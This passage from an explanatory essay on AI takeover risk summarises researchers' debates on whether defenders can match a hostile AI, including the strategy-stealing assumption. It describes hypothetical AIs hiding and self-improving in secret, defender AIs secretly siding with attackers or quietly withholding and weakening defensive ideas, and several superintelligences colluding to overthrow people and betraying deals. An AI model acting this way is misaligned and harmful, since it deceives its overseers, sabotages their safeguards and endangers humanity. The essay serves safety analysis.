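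An attacker might also prepare in secret. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which someone tells an AI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, and make itself more intelligent until it finds a method of attack that works. The attacker would be using a hidden lead in quantity to search for a lead in quality. The factories could be underground, but they would still need energy and materials, so defenders might detect them if they were looking. The defenders would also need to be able to act on what they found.

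Buterin would rather make everyone harder to harm than have a single power watch everyone for threats. A hostile AI could take over such a surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that protection is better where practical, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone armor. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

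### Can defenders copy the attacker's strategy?

Another reason for optimism doesn't depend on any particular defense. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world where an AI with goals opposed to humanity's controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. The assumption is that people can match any strategy the AI has for gaining long-term influence. For instance, if the AI makes money by investing, people can have their own AI make the same investments and keep the profits.

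Jessica Taylor argued that if people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as a hostile AI and able to use them equally well, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. People would then keep 99% of the total influence. "Influence" here means resources that people can use later for whatever they decide they want, which they may not know yet.

Copying a rival's strategy works better for gaining resources than for stopping an attack. Another group can match a hostile AI's investment in a factory, but releasing a second plague in response to the AI's first would help nobody. Christiano lists this asymmetry among eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. An AI that doesn't need people alive could threaten the ecosystems they depend on. The AI may be vulnerable too, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure.

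Threats can also give a small group influence out of proportion to its resources. In one of Christiano's examples, agents with 1% of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it wants the world to survive. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is, but says it could be a big deal.

People are also at a disadvantage because they want things besides long-term influence. Suppose the hostile AI spends all of its 1% on gaining influence and people spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then accounts for about 9% of the total spent on influence (1/10.9). Christiano thinks the AI would gain this advantage only once and that the majority might recover some of it, for example by taxing savings.

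The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would not. An AI that respects its users' mistaken wishes will do worse than one that pursues its goals without such limits, and its users may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that users could give their AI a broad instruction, such as to gather resources and keep them under the users' control, without understanding every step themselves. The AI would rely on an even more capable system to judge which resources were worth having. This reply works only if the users can trust that system.

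Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be useful, and adds that a majority doesn't always need to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something harmful. A reader, Rohin Shah, accepted that people would probably keep their 99% if they didn't fight among themselves and had solved the alignment problem, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. But Shah wasn't sure how the world would reach that starting point. In the scenarios Shah worried about most, people fail to solve the problem and deploy the AI anyway, and the AI then gets most of the resources.

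### Whose side is the defenders' AI on?

A success function treats D as the investment that works for the defender. If the defender's AI secretly supports the attacker, some of D belongs in A, the attacker's investment. Suppose an attacker has 5 units and a defender has 10, a ratio of A to D of 0.5. If 4 of the defender's units switch to the attacker, the attacker has 9 and the defender has 6, and the ratio triples to 1.5. Buying more of the same AI would raise the ratio if more than half of each new purchase also switched when the attack began, at least while the attacker was the weaker side.

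In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski raised the problem that the best AIs in AI 2027 are all allied with each other and would also be the ones developing any new defenses. If one of those defenses threatened their plans, they could avoid inventing it or produce a version that didn't work well. Having thousands of AI companies might not help if they all trained their models with similar methods and data.

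Davidson thought people might notice if an AI held back good ideas for defense. A company's employees could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ways to defend humanity and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be evidence that it was holding back. The company could then train it not to, though Davidson doubted that a real company would go to this much trouble.

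Kokotajlo compared the employees' position toward their company's AI to the public's position toward OpenAI. Many people don't want an AI company to gather unaccountable power, but they can't agree on which reforms it should make, so the company's failure to make any particular reform proves little. An AI could likewise support many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden answered that a company's whole staff has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that a united and suspicious staff would be different, but he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and only a few worried employees.

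Even rival AIs might join forces. Finnveden expects that several hostile superintelligences could together overthrow humanity and divide the gains if no trustworthy superintelligence opposed them. Another commenter suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people. If three AIs shared the world equally, each would get a third, but people might offer 80% to the first AI that helped them. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal against a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them.

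Davidson saw some advantages for humans. People have legal institutions that make their promises more credible, and an AI that wants only a modest amount of resources might accept a modest offer. If several AIs conspired, one of them could also expose the others. With five AIs that each had an independent 10% chance of exposing the plot, the total chance of exposure would be 41%. But if all five had similar training and reasoned alike, they might all keep the secret, and the chance of exposure could be close to 10%.
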